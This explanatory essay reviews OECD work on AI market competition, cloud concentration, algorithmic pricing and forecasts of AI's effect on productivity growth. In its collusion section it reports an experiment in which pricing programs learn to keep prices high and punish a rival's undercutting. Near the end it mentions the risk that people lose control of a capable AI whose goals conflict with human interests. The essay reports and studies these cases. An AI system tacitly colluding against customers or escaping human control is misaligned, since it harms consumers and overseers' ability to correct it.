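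The 2024 paper also raised concerns about acquisitions and pointed to inquiries into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which did not lead to a merger case. The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. The British regulator decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but not control since, so there was no new merger to review. The US Federal Trade Commission studied several such partnerships and published a staff report in January 2025. Merger law applies to changes of control, but a cloud company can tie a developer to itself through investment and computing contracts without taking control. The tie between Microsoft and OpenAI loosened anyway in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

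The 2024 paper also acknowledged that its concerns might not materialise, because open-source developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany could limit the leaders' power and new methods could reduce the need for huge models and datasets. Aleph Alpha soon stopped trying to compete in general-purpose models, but later events supported the broader argument. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a leading model in January 2025 with open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek also offered access at about a tenth of rivals' prices. Chaar and colleagues later cited this research to support the view that competition among developers in several countries can keep AI prices low.

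The price of language models of a given quality has continued to fall, dropping by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year, according to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. Eight of them now offer the best model available at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and they seldom keep that position for more than a few months. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. In December, The Rundown AI reported that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

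So far, no single company has come to dominate the market for AI models. This is probably in part because a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of software, whereas a seller who leaves a marketplace loses its customers. Falling prices don't prove that competition is healthy, because better chips and methods would have lowered costs even under a monopoly. Prices may also rise again if investors are covering developers' losses. Even a lower price per word doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

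Chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated. According to the OECD brief, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main AI chips, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Those shares are old, but Nvidia's profits suggest it still has a strong position. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had made a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. A chip shortage could explain part of that, but a profit of more than half of revenue is hard to reconcile with strong competition. Cheap open models may even help the companies that own the infrastructure. Amazon, which released Ergo, is also the largest cloud provider, and it earns money whichever model customers run on its computers.

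In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure were gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the usual thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It has since confirmed the decision, the first for any cloud service, and given both companies six months to comply (Novinky.cz, *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*). The law is therefore more flexible than its fixed list of duties suggests. It applies to AI mainly through services such as cloud computing and virtual assistants, because its list of covered services has no separate entry for AI models.

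### Collusion by algorithm and in the name of safety

Many firms let software set their prices. Investigators can look for an intention to collude when people write the pricing rules, but software that learns for itself may leave no such evidence. Filippucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Calvano and co-authors, who had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and started by trying prices at random, but they settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program undercut the other, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually raised them again. The programs had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. Competition law usually requires some form of agreement between firms to establish collusion, and the programs had made no agreement.

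One study of German petrol stations found that pricing software raised profit margins at stations with local competitors. In areas with only two stations, margins rose only if both used it. The 2024 paper calls the evidence as a whole conflicting and notes that such software may help customers, for example by passing on lower costs faster.

Filippucci and colleagues also warn that cooperation on safety could weaken competition. They accept that AI developers may need to share information about risks and agree on common standards. But firms that warn each other about coming advances can also use the warnings to avoid competing, and a safety standard written by the leaders may shut out smaller rivals. Filippucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. The promise was meant to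 prevent a reckless race, but it also commits one firm not to compete with another, which may conflict with EU competition law.

They do not say how to resolve this. A sensible rule would let developers share how a model failed or how to test for a danger, but not prices, release dates or plans for computing capacity. Competition authorities could approve such exchanges in advance. A pause in development is harder to allow under such a rule, because its purpose is to make firms hold back together. Governments could impose one by law, so that companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

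### The remedies

The Microsoft case suggests that the merger enforcement Filippucci and colleagues recommend will miss many partnerships unless the rules also cover influence short of control. Their proposals on access to training data and on interoperability (systems working together, which makes it easier to change supplier) are repeated from the 2023 paper. These proposals probably matter most in cloud computing, where moving a company's data and software is slow and expensive. The gatekeeper rules can require interoperability there, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*.

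The 2024 paper approvingly cites Brynjolfsson and Unger's proposal for public support of open-source AI. Such support has become less urgent now that Mistral, Amazon and several Chinese companies voluntarily release strong open models. Small firms and universities still lack the computing power to build on these models, so public money would probably do more good paying for that. Focusing only on competition also overlooks the risks of open weights, since a developer can't take back a released model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

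Filippucci and colleagues say only that governments should consider setting rules in advance for certain types of pricing software. One idea they report is to forbid programs from reacting to competitors' prices. That would make it harder to punish a rival for undercutting, but it would also stop a shop from automatically matching a rival's discount. A narrower ban on software that pools competitors' private data is easier to defend. New York adopted one for residential rents in October 2025.

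They also suggest reforming copyright, because the law on training models on protected work was unsettled. They mention a proposal by the economist Joshua Gans to allow such training but let copyright owners claim compensation if they can show serious commercial harm. This could particularly help new entrants, who would not have to negotiate thousands of licences before they start. It would be worse for individual writers and artists, who would have to prove their losses against much richer companies. Leaving the law uncertain also favours large developers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books in its training data, a sum that would have bankrupted almost any start-up.

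## How his views compare with economists' forecasts of growth from AI

Nicoletti has not published a forecast of how much growth AI will bring. In the 2024 paper, Filippucci and colleagues reviewed other economists' forecasts and asked what conditions the larger ones would require. Chaar and colleagues quoted newer forecasts in 2025 without adding their own, and the 2026 paper by Bontadini and colleagues analyses data that end in 2019. These papers explain what growth from AI depends on, and other economists' forecasts help show how much each factor matters.

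### The range of forecasts

Chaar and colleagues show that economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity growth in the United States. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at about 1 point, and Daron Acemoglu put it close to zero. American productivity had lately been growing by about 1% a year, so Goldman Sachs expected AI to more than double the rate. That would roughly repeat the boom of 1995-2005, when computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 points a year. But the bank's forecast assumed widespread adoption, and its scenarios ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points depending on how capable AI became.

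Nicoletti's OECD colleagues Francesco Filippucci and Peter Gal, who wrote the 2024 paper with him, have also published forecasts without him. In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), they and Matthias Schief estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. In 2025, the three of them and Katharina Laengle estimated a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with high AI exposure, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. In their middle scenario, Italy and Japan gain about half as much as the United States. For Europe, Chaar and colleagues cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.4 points, including one by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

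A small part of the disagreement arises because some forecasts are for labour productivity and others are for multifactor productivity. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's estimate is lower for multifactor productivity, at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points, because labour productivity also rises when firms add capital. Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 points is also for multifactor productivity. His figure for labour productivity would be around 0.1 points, still less than a tenth of what Goldman Sachs expected.

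### The formula behind the estimates

Many of the academic estimates use the same formula, which Chaar and colleagues also use to organise their argument:

productivity gain = adoption × AI exposure × task-level saving

Adoption is the share of firms that regularly use AI. AI exposure is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help people do more efficiently. The task-level saving is how much more productive AI makes people at those tasks.

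To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in ten years 40% of firms use AI, that AI can help with 50% of tasks, and that it makes people 30% more productive at them. Productivity across the economy rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. If only 20% of firms use AI, the gain is 3%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year.

Halving exposure or the task-level saving would reduce growth just as much as halving adoption, but governments have less control over them. Exposure depends heavily on which industries a country has, and those change slowly. Chaar and colleagues therefore argue that policy can do most in the short run by raising adoption. The formula shows how higher adoption would affect growth, but not whether any particular policy would raise adoption.

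Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD based the task-level saving in their G7 estimates on experiments with workers. The results ranged from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding, and they used 30%, the average of the three most precise estimates. Between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed to AI in industries such as finance and software, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They counted only firms that use AI in their core business as adopters, and assumed adoption would follow the paths of electricity, computers and mobile phones. Projected adoption by 2034 is 30% to 60% in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

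Italy, Germany and Japan could match American adoption of AI and still gain less from it. The five industries most exposed to AI make up only about 15% of their economies, compared with about a quarter of the American economy.

Acemoglu reached a far lower figure with the same method. He assumed that AI would affect only about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, compared with 20% (40% × 50%) in the illustration, and that it would cut their total cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade. He argues that most exposed tasks are of low value, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both, according to the summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The point about reliability has weakened since 2024, because AI systems can now complete much longer tasks. The OECD estimates may be out of date for the same reason,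 since even their "expanded" exposure assumes only the language models of 2023 with added software.

The formula also compares the economy before and after AI and spreads the difference evenly over ten years, so it leaves out the early period when firms pay to reorganise but see little benefit. It doesn't include new products or faster research either.

It can also understate output growth by leaving out extra capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives an example. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI can help with 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks, and it cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 log points, or about 36%. Labour earns 60% of national income, so multifactor productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 3%. But GDP is 8.3% higher than it would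 be without AI, because firms also install about 14% more capital, partly to run the tasks AI has taken over.

In *AI Meets Trade*, which Nicoletti also did not co-write, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) extended the OECD estimates to all OECD and G20 countries. They expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person. A country that adopts little AI still gains from trade when foreign firms use AI to make cheaper goods and services. But its own exporters become less competitive against those firms, especially in industries with high AI exposure. Imports can therefore offset only part of the loss from adopting little AI at home, so the case for diffusion remains.

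### Whether faster tasks lead to more output

The formula assumes that time saved on a task turns into output. Software is an early test of this because programmers adopted AI quickly. According to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could explain most of the difference. In an invented example, writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and review take as long as before. A release that took 100 hours of work now takes 64 + 36/2.8 = 77 hours, so the same staff can make 30% more releases. A large gain on one task can therefore produce only a modest gain in output. Releases are an imperfect measure, since each one might contain more or better features. The downloads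 suggest that users got far less than 180% more value, though new software can take time to find users.

Filippucci and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that gains on specific tasks do not translate directly into gains for a firm, and that the firms in studies of such gains are usually keener on AI than most.

The evidence is more encouraging for firms that invested heavily in AI. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment raised firms' productivity by helping them build organisational capital, mainly through the work of staff with AI skills. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, puts the gain at about one percentage point of productivity growth a year. This fits Nicoletti's argument that technology pays off when firms reorganise around it. It is unclear how far the result applies to firms that have no such staff and buy a finished product instead.

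Bottlenecks can also arise between industries. In the 2024 paper's example of Baumol's disease, workers move from information technology to personal services, and aggregate growth falls from 2% to 1.4% once AI's initial boost has faded. With only a fifth of the workforce left in information technology, productivity growth there would have to double from 3% to 6% to keep aggregate growth at 2%.

The loss of 0.6 points happens to equal the gain in the earlier illustration, but the country keeps its higher level of productivity and only grows more slowly from there. Filippucci and colleagues also give reasons why the slowdown might be small. People may still have to do part of the work, AI may create new tasks for them, and richer customers may spend more on services such as engineering, where productivity grows quickly. They worry that very fast progress in AI would leave too little time for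 new tasks and skills to develop.

### Whether AI speeds up research

The formula gives a one-off rise in productivity, however large. Growth can stay higher permanently only if something, most obviously research, keeps pushing the frontier forward.

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek distinguished between two scenarios in 2023. In the first, AI makes people 30% more productive at cognitive work, which accounts for 60% of labour, and this raises overall productivity by 18% over ten years. In the second, AI also helps researchers, which lifts yearly growth from 1.5% to 2.5%.

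Filippucci and colleagues thought the second scenario was fairly optimistic. Growth of 2.5% would require researchers to become two-thirds more productive, but Baily and his co-authors assumed a gain of only 30% for cognitive work in general. The scenario also assumes that more research raises productivity across the economy fully and immediately. With a 30% gain for researchers, the same reasoning would add 0.45 points rather than 1, and slow diffusion would reduce that further. They acknowledged that a French government commission reached similarly high numbers by assuming that AI would match the effect of electricity (1.3 points a year) or computing (0.8).

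In newer work, Korinek, Jones and their colleagues also find only a small effect from research by 2030. In their model, research spending rises in line with GDP. If AI makes the economy 5% larger, the country does 5% more research, and multifactor productivity growth rises from 1% to at most 1.05% a year. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The effect is small because research still depends on physical work, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

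But Korinek and colleagues call this result a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation can reinforce each other. Economists who expect much faster growth emphasise this feedback. If AI can do research, its discoveries improve AI and make the economy richer, which pays for more computers to run more AI researchers. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI as soon as it has the chips. Karger and colleagues describe theoretical models by Philip Trammell and Korinek in which this feedback keeps growth accelerating. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Korinek has co-written papers with both kinds of result, so the difference clearly depends largely on the assumptions about feedback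 and the time horizon.

The software evidence supports the cautious forecasts for now, because the steps that AI did not speed up limited the gain. That may change if AI also learns to design, test and review software, because those steps would no longer be bottlenecks. Laboratory experiments and factory construction may remain slow for much longer.

In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find that AI is materially affecting official US productivity figures. They treat AI as both a general-purpose technology and a tool for innovation. Two of the four authors have written papers with Nicoletti, but he did not work on this one.

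### What economists and forecasters expected in 2026

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal without transforming growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. Some economists thought that population decline and geopolitical instability would cancel out part of AI's boost, so the half-point difference doesn't measure the expected effect of AI alone.

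The surveyed economists also saw a 14% chance that AI would outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. If it did, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with a typical uncertainty range of 1% to 7%. Their reasons for caution included slow diffusion, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

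Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), disagreement about capabilities explains only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. This supports Nicoletti's emphasis on the conditions under which firms use AI. But the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while some of the forecasts are for 2050. Economists who agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about its progress over the next 20 years would therefore appear to disagree only about economics.

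The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey of a separate panel, from April and May. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's date was 2047.

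AI may already be progressing faster than these dates imply. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still under way. But the panel did not forecast growth, and AGI could arrive well before firms work out how to use it.

### What each view implies for his recommendations

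Korinek and colleagues built three scenarios that roughly match the main groups of forecasts. They attach no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Comparable forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu; OECD economists |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Goldman Sachs; Aghion and Bunel |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Economists who study AGI and explosive growth |

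If Acemoglu is right, spreading AI deserves little special effort, since doubling a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year adds only another 0.1. Better management and more open markets would still be worthwhile because they help firms use any technology, but a subsidy for AI in particular would be hard to defend.

Nicoletti and his co-authors' recommendations best fit growth forecasts in the middle of the range, where the gains are large enough to matter and depend on how many firms use AI well and whether weak competition keeps its price high. In the Karger survey, 72% of economists supported one of his main proposals, retraining workers whose jobs AI threatens. But they expected it to add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in 2030, even if AI advanced rapidly, and gave it a 10% chance of becoming policy.

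Explosive growth would change the order of policy priorities. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year in 2030, labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Slow adoption by lagging firms would still reduce output, but providing an income to people without work would be more urgent. Retraining would help less if AI soon took over the new jobs too. Redistribution, which Nicoletti and his co-authors place after competition and access, would probably have to come first. Competition policy would still matter because it would affect who received the profits.

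### Planning for human-level AI and existential risk

Filippucci and colleagues briefly consider such futures in their 2024 paper. They describe AI that surpasses human abilities and improves itself as "a probably longer-term challenge". They warn that people might lose control of it, and that a very capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests could threaten humanity's existence. In their less extreme case, AI takes over nearly all jobs, and the transition is very difficult even with generous redistribution.

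Filippucci and colleagues report other economists' arguments for slowing AI down or regulating it tightly, without clearly adopting them. Charles Jones, for example, argues that restraint by a single responsible company would do little because profit-seeking rivals would carry on, so governments would have to act and cooperate across borders. They also mention audits and laws that make developers liable for harm. They treat AI's risks partly as an economic problem, since a public backlash could also hold back useful AI.

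This is in tension with their first priority. Stronger competition and wider access speed up the spread of AI, while a government worried about losing control might want fewer developers and slower releases. The two aims are compatible for ordinary business software but much harder to combine for the most capable models. Filippucci and colleagues do not explain when one aim should take priority over the other.

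They respond to this uncertainty by recommending a "portfolio approach", borrowed from Korinek and a co-author, in which governments prepare adaptable plans for scenarios from business as usual to AGI. This is sensible when forecasts of the yearly gain run from 0.1 percentage points to more than 10. Some measures, such as better adoption data and stronger unemployment insurance, would be useful in nearly every scenario, while others, such as a new system of income support, could wait for clear signs of rapid change. The 2024 paper does not specify what those signs would be or who should watch for them.
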